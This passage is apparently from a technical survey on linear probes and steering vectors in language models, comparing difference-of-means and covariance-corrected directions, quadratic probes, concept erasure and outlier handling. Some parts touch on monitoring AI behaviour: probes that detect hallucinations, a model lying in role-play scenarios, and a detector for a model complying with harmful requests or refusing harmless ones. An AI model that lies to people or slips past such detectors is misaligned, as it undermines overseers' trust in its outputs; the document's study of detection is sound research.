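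| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

For truthfulness, a good probe is a weak steering vector. At λ = τ, it had 21–64% of the effect of Δμ, and no direction had a clearly larger effect than Δμ. The largest gain over Δμ was 9.6%, in Qwen, just under the 10% threshold that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

The Gemma results show most clearly that a direction can classify poorly and still change the model's behaviour. Gemma's difference of means barely works as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truth and 0.63 for sentiment, but it changed the truthfulness margin by 0.56 nats, nearly as much as in Qwen and more than in Llama.

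### Why the best steering direction can lie elsewhere

For small pushes, we can write down the direction with the largest effect at a given K. Let g be the gradient of the behavioural measure with respect to the activation. A push of strength a along w changes the behaviour by about a·gᵀw. Its side effect is about ½a²wᵀFw, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions on neutral text are to movement in each direction. Maximising the effect at a fixed K therefore means maximising

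(gᵀw)² / (wᵀFw).

This has the same form as Fisher's criterion, so the solution is w ∝ F⁻¹g. Both g and F depend on the later layers of the model, and neither Δμ nor Σ appears. A direction computed from labelled activations therefore steers well only if it resembles F⁻¹g. Sadeghi and Becker used 14 directions along one curve, so they cannot rule out a much better direction elsewhere.

Δμ does seem to be a reasonable guess for g. Sadeghi and Becker tested the assumption that behaviour responds only to the component of a push along Δμ, which predicts

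effect of w_λ / effect of Δμ ≈ (a_λ / a_Δμ) · cos(w_λ, Δμ),

where a_λ and a_Δμ are the strengths at which the two directions use up the budget. The prediction had a correlation of 0.91–1.00 with the measured effects along the family. Near the probing end, the cosine was only 0.25–0.46, and the budget allowed pushes 1.3–1.5 times as strong as along Δμ, which is not enough to compensate.

Under Marks and Tegmark's scaling, the push along a probe with a cosine of 0.25–0.46 would have been 0.25–0.46 times as long as Δμ. When side effects were equal, the push along the probe was roughly three to six times longer than that, but it still steered truthfulness less than Δμ did. So the short pushes in their LLaMA-2-13B experiment probably exaggerated the advantage of Δμ without creating it, assuming that logistic probes behave like the regularised closed-form ones.

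The prediction fails for sentiment. At λ = 100τ in Qwen, the predicted effect is 1.19 times that of Δμ, but the measured effect was 1.51 times, so some of the movement away from Δμ must also have steered the model.

### The sentiment exception

The sentiment results at first seem to support correcting the direction. The best sentiment probe had 0.99–1.11 times the steering effect of Δμ, and the chosen intermediate direction gained 27–56% on new data.

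Much of this gain came from a mismatch between the probe's texts and the steering prompts. The probe read the last token of a review of up to 120 words, but steering began after 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". As a control, Sadeghi and Becker estimated the sentiment directions from the steering prompts, at the token where steering begins. The gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The effect of the direction at λ = τ fell from 76–100% of the effect of Δμ to 22–54%. With Δμ estimated at that token, the sentiment results look much more like the truthfulness results. The control also shortened the texts, which lowered the best AUROC by 0.014–0.025, so the change in position may not be the only cause.

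The truthfulness control removed an instruction from the steering prompt and changed the separator between question and answer. In Gemma, this cut the effect of Δμ from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. The ratios in that row of the table are high because they are relative to this weaker baseline, which makes them poor evidence for a correction. An intermediate direction reached 0.39 nats on new data, less than Δμ had achieved with the original prompt.

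The order of the two optima is more stable than the size of any gain. With matched texts, the best steering direction was still closer to Δμ than the best probing direction in all six combinations. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the original comparison at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of 14, and found the same order in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where Δμ did not steer at all. In 55 of the 59 cases, the best ranges for probing and steering did not overlap, although their criterion allows overlap. The best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond with budgets from a quarter to four times the original.

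Rotating activations towards a direction, instead of adding it, ranked the directions in the same order in the four combinations where rotation could reach the budget. With rotation, an intermediate direction beat Δμ on truthfulness by 40% in Qwen and 73% in Llama. But the rotation used a gate that opened more on the test prompts than on the neutral text used to set the budget, especially for the intermediate directions. These directions may therefore have done better because they were applied more strongly.

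Δμ and the probe direction differed less for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker used 4,000 trivia questions and contrasted those the model never answered correctly in six attempts with those it answered correctly at least once. They tested whether steering towards "unknown" made the model say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. For wrong answers that the model did not repeat consistently, Δμ raised abstention by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, and a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1. However, cross-validation had placed these probes at 3τ to 32τ in at least some of the data, so their directions had already moved much of the way towards Δμ.

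All these effects are changes in log-likelihood or abstention, and a larger margin for the true answer doesn't necessarily change which answer the model gives. K measures disturbance only on neutral text, so two directions with equal K could differ in how much they damage the answers to the test questions.

### A probe and a push are different kinds of vector

Probing and steering differ partly because Δμ and Σ⁻¹Δμ respond differently to a change of coordinates. If we record one coordinate of the activations in units ten times smaller, its values and the corresponding entry of Δμ become ten times larger. The corresponding entry of Σ⁻¹Δμ becomes ten times smaller, which keeps the score the same. The effect of adding Σ⁻¹Δμ to an activation therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units, while the effect of adding Δμ does not.

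Sadeghi and Becker tested a version of this by moving directions between models. They used neutral text to fit a linear map M from model A's activations to model B's, and another map N from B's to A's. A displacement d in A becomes Md in B. A probe w on A becomes Nᵀw on B, because applying Nᵀw to an activation in B gives the same score as mapping that activation to A with N and applying w.

The choice of rule had a large effect when Gemma was the source. Gemma's Δμ steered Llama and Qwen with 62–81% of the effect of their own differences of means when transferred as a displacement, but with between −13% and 7% when transferred as a probe. Across all pairs of models, transferred differences of means kept 44–93% of the steering effect, a wider range than the 81–91% of above-chance AUROC reported earlier for transferred probes. The maps fitted the truth and sentiment texts less well than neutral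 text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

### When a partial correction helps

The units argument is a reason not to steer the model with a probe's weights, but steering with Δμ can also be flawed, as the earlier examples with a confound showed. A partial correction may reduce this problem.

The ridge direction multiplies each component of Δμ by λ/(e + λ), where e is the within-class variance along that component's axis. Let τ be the average of these variances. At λ = 32τ, a component of average variance keeps 97% of its size, and one with 320 times the average variance keeps 9%, so the correction shrinks a few high-variance components and leaves the rest almost unchanged. At λ = τ, a component of average variance keeps 50%, and one with a hundredth of the average variance keeps 99%. The direction then leans towards axes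 along which activations hardly vary, so pushing activations along it moves them to unusual values.

This would explain why 10τ–100τ is often a good range for steering. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that Gemma's Δμ has a large component that helps neither to read the concept nor to steer it. Steering along this component adds side effects, which must stay within a limit, without contributing to the behaviour. A mild correction removes the component if its variance is high.

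Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use covariance to remove components without inverting a matrix. Their method needs examples of several concepts. It takes the displacement of the target concept's mean from the average of all the concept means. It also computes a scatter matrix S_c for each concept, which combines the spread of its examples with the displacement of its mean. The leading eigenvectors of

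S_target − r · (average S_c of the other concepts)

span the directions in which the target varies more than the others do, with r setting the weight of the others. Projecting the displacement onto this subspace gives the steering vector. Components outside the subspace disappear, and no component grows.

Xenos and colleagues planted a confound by drawing about 90% of the training examples for ten concepts from a single cluster of topics. The unprojected displacement then had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its steering score was 46% lower than with balanced data. The projected vector had a cosine of 0.07, and its score was 12% lower. Deleting the topic's direction by hand, which requires knowing that direction, scored only slightly higher than the projection (0.58 against 0.54).

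On ordinary data, the method beat the plain difference of means in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, which scores how well a model expresses a concept while staying fluent and following instructions, the gain was 75–151%. Projecting the plain difference of means also improved it, so the different reference point does not explain the whole gain. The full results depend on tuning the subspace size and r for each concept. With both fixed, the method beat every other activation-steering method in 10 of the 12 combinations. The study supports removing shared variation from Δμ, but it does not test Σ⁻¹Δμ or a ridge direction, so it is not evidence for the correction used for probes.

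A different task provides evidence on the whole path from Fisher's direction to Δμ and beyond. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to recognise birds without relying on the background. In the training images of their version of the Waterbirds dataset, every waterbird has a water background and every landbird has a land background, so a classifier can fit the labels using either the bird or the background. They estimated a background direction and penalised the classifier for depending on it.

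An appendix explains why the pattern v is the right direction for this purpose. If changing the background moves an activation by δv, the output of a linear classifier with weights u changes by δuᵀv. The output therefore stays the same only if u is perpendicular to v. Making u perpendicular to the filter Σ⁻¹v does not guarantee this.

Fel and colleagues then varied the direction with a method called continuum regression. For a direction v of length 1, let V = vᵀΣv be the variance of the activations along it and R² the squared correlation between the score vᵀx and the label. The method maximises

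R² · V^γ.

At γ = 0, only predictive power counts, and the best direction is Fisher's. At γ = 1, the product R²V is proportional to (vᵀΔμ)², which is largest when v points along Δμ. As γ grows further, the best direction turns towards the axis of greatest variance.

For γ between 0 and 1, this is the ridge family again. Since R² is proportional to (vᵀΔμ)²/V, the task is to maximise (vᵀΔμ)²V^(γ−1). Setting the derivative to zero under the constraint on length gives

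v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, with λ = γV/(1 − γ).

Here Σ is the total covariance, which produces the same set of directions as the within-class covariance.

Fisher's direction, which applies the full covariance correction, performed worst. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 61% with a linear classifier and 63% with a nonlinear one, below the result for a logistic probe's direction. Accuracy rose quickly as the direction moved towards Δμ and levelled off for γ between 1 and 2. The nonlinear classifier did best near γ = 1.5, about 1.5 points above its accuracy with Δμ. A slight move towards high-variance directions therefore helped, whereas a covariance correction moves away from them. The experiment trained an image classifier, so it cannot show how a language model would respond to steering, but it agrees with the steering results that the direction should follow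 how activations change with the concept.

For steering, a partial correction is worth trying if Δμ includes variation that isn't part of the concept, such as a skewed mix of topics, or if the only labelled texts differ from the prompts to be steered. Where possible, estimating Δμ from those prompts is a more direct remedy. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker chose, correction improved steering little or not at all for truthfulness in the main runs, or for sentiment in Llama and Gemma once the labelled texts matched the prompts.

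The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of λ. At layer 20 of Qwen, an intermediate direction moved the truthfulness margin by 0.30 nats and Δμ moved it by only 0.13, so the correction appeared to help. At layer 14, Δμ moved the margin by 0.59 nats, more than either direction did at layer 20, though the budget for side effects also differed between the layers.

These comparisons test the exact corrected direction, Σ⁻¹Δμ, as a steering vector less than they might appear to. As explained earlier, the small-λ end of Sadeghi and Becker's family is not Σ⁻¹Δμ, so its near-zero effect on truthfulness is little evidence about a well-estimated correction. Their results at λ = τ are the best available substitute. Testing Σ⁻¹Δμ would require several times as many labelled examples as each activation vector has entries, with the same limit on side effects.

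## When the two classes have different covariances

The corrected direction and the rest of the ridge family use a single matrix Σ for both classes. If false statements are more scattered than true ones, or scattered along different axes, Σ₁ and Σ₀ differ and the quadratic term of the log-likelihood ratio,

−½ xᵀ(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹)x,

no longer cancels. A linear probe leaves this term out and so loses information. The pooled Σ also becomes a compromise between two matrices, and the compromise depends on how many examples of each class the training set contains.

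### Quadratic discriminant analysis

Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) keeps the quadratic term. It estimates a mean μ and a covariance Σ for each class and uses them to compute the squared distance (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) from x to that class's mean. It then picks the nearer class, after adjusting for the determinant of each covariance and for the class proportions. If the classes are Gaussian and their means and covariances are known, no classifier has a lower expected error rate.

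The simplest case has one dimension and equal means. Let true statements follow N(0, 1) and false ones N(0, 9). Every linear score is a multiple of x and is symmetric around zero in both classes, so its AUROC is 0.5. The two densities are equal at |x| = 1.57. A rule that calls a statement false when |x| exceeds 1.57 correctly classifies 88% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones, or 74% overall with balanced classes.

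In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) built a similar case in 64 dimensions. They embedded two features, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1, and labelled each point by whether a = b. The two classes have the same mean, but the covariance of a and b is +1 in one and −1 in the other. A linear probe reached 50% balanced accuracy, and a quadratic probe reached 100%.

QDA is hard to fit to activations. LDA needs only the product Σ⁻¹Δμ, but QDA needs both inverse covariance matrices, and in 4,096 dimensions its quadratic term alone has 8.4 million coefficients. Each class also needs more than 4,096 examples for its estimated covariance to be invertible. Even if the true covariances are equal, sampling error makes the two estimates differ, so QDA fits a quadratic term that is only noise.

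Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, get around this in two ways. The first adds the pooled covariance to each class's estimate and then shrinks the result towards a spherical covariance, which makes the two matrices more alike as well as invertible. The second trains a quadratic probe directly on the labels but restricts its quadratic term to a low rank. At rank one, this term is the product of two linear scores, (uᵀx)(vᵀx), so it has 8,192 coefficients in 4,096 dimensions.

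### The best linear rules

Suppose we keep the probe linear anyway. For Gaussian classes, the scores of each class are also Gaussian, and the weights w affect them only through three numbers: the gap wᵀΔμ and the variances wᵀΣ₁w and wᵀΣ₀w. At the best w for any smooth criterion, some combination of the gradients of these numbers must be zero. The gradients are Δμ, 2Σ₁w and 2Σ₀w, so as long as the gap matters to the criterion,

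w ∝ (aΣ₁ + bΣ₀)⁻¹Δμ

for some numbers a and b. Anderson and Bahadur (1962), in *Classification into two Multivariate Normal Distributions with Different Covariance Matrices*, worked out which linear rules are admissible, meaning that no other linear rule reduces one type of error without increasing the other. Gyamfi, Brusey and colleagues (2017), in *Linear classifier design under heteroscedasticity in Linear Discriminant Analysis*, give the Anderson–Bahadur rule in a form with a single parameter s:

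w = [sΣ₀ + (1 − s)Σ₁]⁻¹Δμ, with the cut at wᵀμ₁ − (1 − s)wᵀΣ₁w.

*Geometric interpretation of admissible linear decision boundaries for two multivariate normal distributions* (Bechtel, Gavin and Bachand, 1971) describes these boundaries using an ellipsoid of equal density around each mean. When the two ellipsoids are enlarged until they touch, the plane tangent to both at that point is an admissible boundary. Different ratios of their sizes give different boundaries.

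The criteria discussed so far differ only in how they weight the two covariances.

| Method or criterion | Weight on Σ₁ | Weight on Σ₀ |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | share of true examples | share of false examples |
| Highest AUROC | ½ | ½ |
| Fewest errors | 1 − s, found by search | s, found by search |
| Logistic regression | uncertainty on true examples | uncertainty on false examples |

The first row is why the corrected direction depends on class balance. Let Σ₁ = diag(1, 9), Σ₀ = diag(9, 1) and Δμ = (1, 1). With equal numbers of true and false statements, the pooled covariance is diag(5, 5) and the corrected direction is (1, 1). If 80% of the statements are true, the pooled covariance becomes diag(2.6, 7.4) and the direction turns by 26°, to about (1, 0.35), even though the model and the concept are the same. Δμ doesn't change, because it is computed from each class's mean separately.

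The turn does little harm here, lowering the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.66, but it is easy to avoid. With unequal covariances the AUROC is

Φ(wᵀΔμ / √(wᵀ(Σ₁ + Σ₀)w)),

which is largest for w ∝ (Σ₁ + Σ₀)⁻¹Δμ. Averaging the two class covariances with equal weights therefore removes the dependence on class balance and, for Gaussian classes, also gives the linear probe with the highest AUROC.

The direction with the highest AUROC doesn't always make the fewest errors. With balanced classes and a cut at the midpoint, (1, 1) classifies 62% of the statements in the example correctly. A search over s finds a rule with weights of about (1, 0.08) that gets 69% right, although its AUROC is only 0.63. This rule puts nearly all its weight on the first coordinate, where true statements vary much less than false ones, and places the cut just below the cloud of true statements. QDA gets 81% right, and would still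 get 80% if the means were equal, so most of the information in this example is in the covariances.

Gyamfi and colleagues point out that the value of s that gives the fewest errors has no closed form and may not lie between 0 and 1, particularly when the classes are unbalanced. In the example it is about −0.03 even though the classes are balanced, so a search from 0 to 1 would narrowly miss it.

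### What logistic regression does

With unequal covariances, logistic regression and LDA no longer agree, even with unlimited data. The earlier derivation with Stein's lemma still works if each class keeps its own covariance. Without a penalty it gives

(c₁Σ₁ + c₀Σ₀)w = AΔμ,

where c₁ is the share of true statements multiplied by their average p(1 − p), and c₀ is the same quantity for false statements. Since p(1 − p) is largest near p = ½, logistic regression gives more weight to the covariance of the class with more uncertain examples. If the classes overlap heavily, p(1 − p) is similar in both and the direction is close to that of LDA. If they are well separated, the two directions can differ considerably.

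*Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (Glasserman and Li, 2021) studies the case where one class grows without bound while the other stays fixed. If the majority class is Gaussian, the logistic direction tends to Σ₀⁻¹Δμ, where Σ₀ is the majority's covariance. This limit doesn't depend on the rare class's covariance, so it is the same as if both classes had covariance Σ₀. This agrees with the formula above, because c₁ shrinks faster than c₀ as true statements become rare. In the two-dimensional example, if the majority class had covariance diag(1, 9), the direction would tend to (1, 0.11), 39° from the direction for balanced classes.

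The direction in this limit depends on the loss function. For Gaussian classes, the exponential loss used in AdaBoost, a boosting method, weights both covariances equally. Glasserman and Li also note that logistic regression with a penalty on the weights breaks down because its weights shrink to zero. If the penalty λ on the average loss is fixed, the term λI in the formula eventually outweighs c₁Σ₁ + c₀Σ₀, so the direction approaches the difference of means, Δμ. A probe for a rare behaviour may therefore point along Σ₀⁻¹Δμ or Δμ, depending on the penalty strength, which papers often leave at its default.

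### Equal means and linear erasure

A result about removing concepts from activations describes exactly what linear probes can use. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the following two statements are equivalent:

- The classes have the same mean.
- For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

If the class means are equal, no linear probe has a lower average convex loss than the best constant score. By Jensen's inequality, a probe's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. With equal means, the average score is the same in both classes, so giving every statement that score does at least as well as the probe. If the means differ, logistic regression can improve on the best constant. At zero weights and the best constant, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights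 is −π(1 − π)Δμ, so a small step along Δμ lowers the loss.

Belrose and colleagues use the theorem to erase a concept while changing the activations as little as possible on average. Their method whitens the activations, removes the component along the whitened difference of means and undoes the whitening. For a yes-or-no concept, this simplifies to

x − Δμ · ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) / (ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ),

where m is the overall mean. The formula uses both directions: it reads the concept with the corrected direction Σ⁻¹Δμ and subtracts it along the difference of means Δμ.

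Erasure equalizes the class means but leaves differences in covariance. If the two classes are distributed as N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), their means are already equal, so erasure would change nothing, yet a threshold on |x| still classifies 74% of examples correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) therefore also tests erased activations with nonlinear classifiers.

The theorem also covers only convex losses, which exclude accuracy and AUROC. In the same example, the linear rule "false if x exceeds 1.57" is right 62% of the time. He and colleagues note that equal means do not force every linear score to have an AUROC of 0.5. Equal means do force this for Gaussian classes. But suppose every true statement scores 0, while false statements score −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, but a true statement outscores a false one 90% of the time, so the AUROC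 is 0.9.

### Is the signal in language models only a shift of the mean?

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) tested probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets of factual and hallucinated responses. Averaged over the nine combinations, projecting activations onto Δμ gave an AUROC of 0.834, LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage gave 0.920, and logistic regression with a tuned L2 penalty gave 0.952. Correcting for the pooled covariance therefore improved detection substantially. Lee and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap of 0.032 may come from non-Gaussian classes or the effect of the penalty. Unequal covariances could also contribute, because they make the logistic regression direction differ from the LDA direction.

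The evidence that the covariances are equal is weak. Lee and colleagues took the 20 largest eigenvalues of each class's covariance on one dataset, TruthfulQA, and correlated the two lists. They found correlations of 0.964, 0.980 and 0.982, and concluded that the signal is not a difference in covariance.

This test would miss both differences in the examples above. Multiplying a covariance by nine multiplies all its eigenvalues by nine and leaves the correlation at 1. Swapping diag(1, 9) for diag(9, 1) changes only the orientation, so the sorted eigenvalues are identical. Two lists sorted from largest to smallest also tend to be highly correlated. If one list falls as 1/k and the other as 1/k², their correlation over 20 values is 0.96, although the last values differ by a factor of 20.

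A second result in the study is less informative than it looks. When Lee and colleagues removed the component along Δμ, a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.499. The removal makes the class means equal, so the erasure theorem predicts this drop on the training data whatever the covariances are. The prediction is only approximate for held-out data, because they estimated Δμ on the training data alone. Fitting a nonlinear probe after the removal would be a more informative test.

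Their comparison with a small neural network is better evidence. A network with 256 hidden units could exploit differences in covariance, but its AUROC was within 0.002 of logistic regression's in all nine combinations. Any quadratic signal was therefore either weak, redundant with the linear one, or too hard to learn from 4,000–20,000 examples in about 4,000 dimensions.

*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), by contrast, studies other concepts and reports that the covariances differ significantly between well-separated domains, such as academic fields. It models each class as a Gaussian in the first 50 principal components, estimated from 100 sentences. The covariance difference between hate speech and other text was about a third as large and was not consistent across models, but the covariance still accounted for 93–94% of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two fitted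 Gaussians.

Sampling error alone could produce that share, so it is not evidence that the covariances differ. With 50 dimensions and 100 sentences per class, two samples from the same Gaussian would on average give a covariance term of about 27 nats, and a small difference of means would look negligible next to that term.

### Quadratic probes against linear ones

Quadratic terms help most clearly when a label combines two features. Lee and Kondor tested whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using three small Pythia language models. They trained 30 linear probes, applied them to both words and fitted classifiers to the resulting 60 scores. A linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.73–0.76. Adding a single product of two linear scores, which is a rank-one quadratic term, raised it to 0.90–0.96. A full quadratic classifier reached only 0.82–0.87 because it overfitted even in 60 dimensions,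 with a training AUROC of at least 0.995.

A safety example from Lee and Kondor has the same structure. They wanted to detect when a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The label depends on whether the refusal matches the risk of the request, so neither determines it alone. A linear classifier using one score for risk and one for refusal still reached an AUROC of 0.906, but a rank-one quadratic classifier reached 0.976.

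The advantage of a quadratic probe is less clear for an ordinary concept read from one activation. Zhu and Khalili trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The linear probe was 92.9% accurate, and quadratic probes of rank one, two and four were between 88.9% and 94.7% accurate. These results give little reason to prefer a quadratic probe by default, though they don't show whether the covariances are equal.

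Zhu and Khalili also steer with the gradient of the quadratic score, which for Gaussian classes is

Σ₁⁻¹(μ₁ − x) − Σ₀⁻¹(μ₀ − x).

The steering push depends on the current activation x, but if the covariances are equal it is the constant vector Σ⁻¹Δμ. Llama-2-7B chose the true answer to 35.4% of TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions when steered with a rank-one version of the push, compared with 33.8% when steered with Δμ. The gap is about the size of the variation between runs, and each method's strength was chosen to maximise this same score. Replacing the varying push with its average lowered the figure to 33.7%, so any gain came from adapting to x. When the push is constant, the earlier objections to steering with a probe's weights still apply.

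### Checking whether the covariances differ

The classical test for equal covariances, Box's M, compares the log determinants of the two covariance estimates with that of the pooled estimate. It requires more examples per class than dimensions, and heavy-tailed data can make it reject equality when the covariances are equal. With enough data, it also detects differences too small to affect a probe, so the following checks focus on differences that matter for the probe.

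1. Fit the probe on one part of the data and compare the variance of its scores between the classes on another part. With 200 Gaussian examples per class, a ratio between about 0.76 and 1.32 is consistent with equal variances. Outside that range, the scores are not valid log-odds, but fitting a quadratic function of the score to the labels can repair them.
2. Compute the corrected direction three times, from each class's covariance and from their equal-weight average, with the same λ relative to τ. Compare the angles and the held-out AUROCs. To find out how much of the disagreement is noise, subtract each class's mean, shuffle the labels among the centred activations and repeat the calculation many times.
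3. Project the activations onto a few dozen directions, remove the difference of means as estimated on the training part, and fit a quadratic probe. If its AUROC on held-out data is clearly above 0.5, the classes differ in covariance or in some other aspect of their shape.

The third check needs held-out data because, in many dimensions, two samples always seem to differ in variance along some directions. With 50 dimensions and 100 examples per class, random-matrix theory predicts that the ratio of the estimated variances ranges from about 1/14 to 14 across directions, even if the true covariances are identical. With 4,096 dimensions and the same number of examples, one class's sample varies along some directions in which the other's doesn't vary at all.

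Projecting onto fewer dimensions makes the covariance estimates reliable, but the check then covers only those dimensions. For example, equal covariances in the first 50 principal components are weak evidence that the covariances are also equal in the thousands of low-variance directions left out.

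## When a class is not a single Gaussian cloud

Even if the two classes have equal covariances, they need not be Gaussian. The activations for true statements may form several clusters or include a few extreme values. Some statements are neither true nor false, so they belong to neither class. The corrected direction Σ⁻¹Δμ is often still useful in these cases, but the probabilities and thresholds that come with it may not be.

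### What holds for any shape

As shown earlier, Σ⁻¹Δμ maximises Fisher's criterion for classes of any shape. The maximum, D², also guarantees a minimum AUROC. By Cantelli's inequality, a random quantity falls k or more standard deviations below its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). Subtract the corrected score of a random false statement from that of a random true one. If Σ is the equal-weight average of the class covariances, this difference has mean D² and variance 2D², so

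AUROC ≥ D²/(D² + 2).

For D = 3, the guaranteed minimum is 0.82, while the Gaussian formula gives 0.98.

As a one-dimensional example, let the scores of false statements follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and let the scores of true statements follow the same distribution shifted up by 3. The variances are equal and D is 3. LDA cuts at the midpoint, 2.5, which gives an error rate of 4.1%. No true statement scores below 3, so moving the cut to 3 lowers the error rate to 2.5%.

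The probabilities are much further off. Above 3, the true-statement density is e³ times the false-statement density, so every statement there has a 95% chance of being true. For a statement at 7, LDA gives log-odds of 13.5, or a one in 730,000 chance of being false, when the real chance is one in 21. The AUROC is still 0.975, close to the 0.983 that the Gaussian formula predicts, so a good AUROC does not show that the probabilities are right.

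### Affirmative and negated statements

Negation splits each class into two clusters. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied statements on six topics together with their negations, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" and "The city of Bhopal is not in India". Their model of the activations amounts to

x = tθG + tpθP + pθN + noise,

where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the polarity p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction θG points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction θP points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. The last direction, θN, separates affirmative from negated statements.

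The product tp is +1 whenever the city is in the country named, whether or not the sentence contains "not". So θP may just be the direction of "close association", the confound discussed earlier.

The difference of means depends on which statements the training set contains:

- affirmative only: Δμ = 2θG + 2θP
- negated only: Δμ = 2θG − 2θP
- both, in equal numbers: Δμ = 2θG

The inner product of the first two is 4(‖θG‖² − ‖θP‖²). They are therefore perpendicular if θG and θP have the same length, broadly opposed if θP is longer, and broadly aligned if θG is longer. This accounts for a pattern in Marks and Tegmark's plots. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, statements about cities and their negations separate in opposite directions. By layer 12 the two axes are roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they align. In terms of θG and θP, this means that θG grows relative to θP across the layers.

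If θG and θP are equally long and the noise is spherical, a probe trained only on affirmative statements has an AUROC of 0.5 on negated ones. Correcting for the covariance doesn't help, because tp is constant within each class of affirmative statements. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from five topics and tested them on the sixth. θG had an AUROC close to 1 for both polarities, while θP had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

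With balanced data and noise of variance 1 in every direction, the class covariances are

Σ₁ = I + (θN + θP)(θN + θP)ᵀ and Σ₀ = I + (θN − θP)(θN − θP)ᵀ.

The two class covariances differ because θP enters them with opposite signs, and a quadratic rule could use this difference. The cross terms cancel when the two are averaged, which gives the pooled covariance I + θNθNᵀ + θPθPᵀ. The distance between the two clusters of a class then counts as ordinary spread.

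For example, let θG = (1.5, 0, 0), θN = (1, 2, 0) and θP = (0, 0, 1.5). When projected onto θG, the true statements have clusters at 2.5 (affirmative) and 0.5 (negated), and the false ones have clusters at −0.5 (affirmative) and −2.5 (negated). A cut at zero mislabels 31% of the statements in the two inner clusters and 0.6% of those in the two outer ones.

| Rule | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Difference of means, one threshold | 15.7% |
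| Corrected direction, one threshold | 8.5% |
| Difference of means, one threshold per polarity | 6.7% |
| Separate direction and threshold per polarity | 1.7% |

The corrected direction, (5, −2, 0) up to length, nearly halves the error rate even though neither class is Gaussian, because the correction handles polarity like any other interfering feature. The methods in the last two rows require knowing each statement's polarity. The method in the last row does best because, once the polarity is known, θP also helps to tell true from false.

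Bürger and colleagues correct for polarity without inverting the full covariance. Their method, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), subtracts each dataset's mean and uses least squares to estimate the θG and θP that best predict the activations from the labels. With balanced data, this makes θG half the uncorrected difference of means. TTPD then finds a polarity direction by logistic regression, projects each activation onto θG and the polarity direction, and fits a second logistic regression to the two projections. The final score is still a weighted sum of the entries of x, so TTPD is in effect a covariance correction for one known source of interference. In the example above, it would find nearly the same direction as the full correction.

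The threshold can be wrong even when the direction separates the classes well. When Bürger and colleagues left the city statements out of training, true and false ones separated perfectly along θG, with an AUROC of 1.0. TTPD still misclassified about 200 of the 1,496 statements, and all of the errors were false statements labelled as true. They saw the same pattern when the model lied in role-play scenarios, where the AUROC was about 1.00 but the accuracy was 94%, and most of the errors were lies that TTPD labelled as truthful.

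### Heavy tails and outlier coordinates

A few coordinates of the residual stream can have values far larger than the rest, called massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) measures two properties separately. The first is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and rises when a few values dominate. The second is the ratio of the largest to the median of the coordinates' mean absolute activations, which is high when the same coordinates are large for every input.

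A coordinate that is usually near 0 but occasionally jumps to 100 can distort both Δμ and Σ, while one that always equals 500 affects neither, because both depend only on differences between activations. A coordinate's size is also a poor guide to its importance in the model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that each transformer block normalises its input, so a coordinate can become very large without much changing what the next block computes.

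Suppose a dataset has 200 true and 200 false statements, and a coordinate unrelated to truth has a standard deviation of 1, except that one true statement has the value 100. This outlier moves the corresponding entry of Δμ by 0.5, five times its usual standard error. It also raises the pooled variance from 1 to about 26, so the weight in the corrected direction is only 0.02. The same correction would also suppress a useful coordinate. If the class means truly differed by 1, the correct weight would be 1, and the outlier would reduce it to 0.06. In general, an outlier of size A among n examples split evenly between the classes shifts the difference of means by 2A/n and adds about A²/n to the variance. A large outlier therefore distorts the difference of means and leaves the coordinate with little weight in the corrected direction.

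Outlier coordinates also inflate the average variance τ. If 4,095 coordinates have variance 1 and one has variance 40,960, τ is about 11. A ridge penalty of λ = τ then leaves most of the space almost uncorrected.

Clipping replaces values beyond a limit with the limit. With a limit of 5, the outlier shifts Δμ by only 0.025 and raises the variance to 1.06. The limit should come from medians or quantiles, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. New activations need the same clipping, or a single value of 100 could dominate a score.

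Standardising keeps high-variance coordinates from dominating Δμ, the principal components or a penalty on the weights, but it does not remove outliers. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which detects hallucinations, standardises the activations, applies principal component analysis and fits a penalised logistic regression. The three steps combine into a single linear probe.

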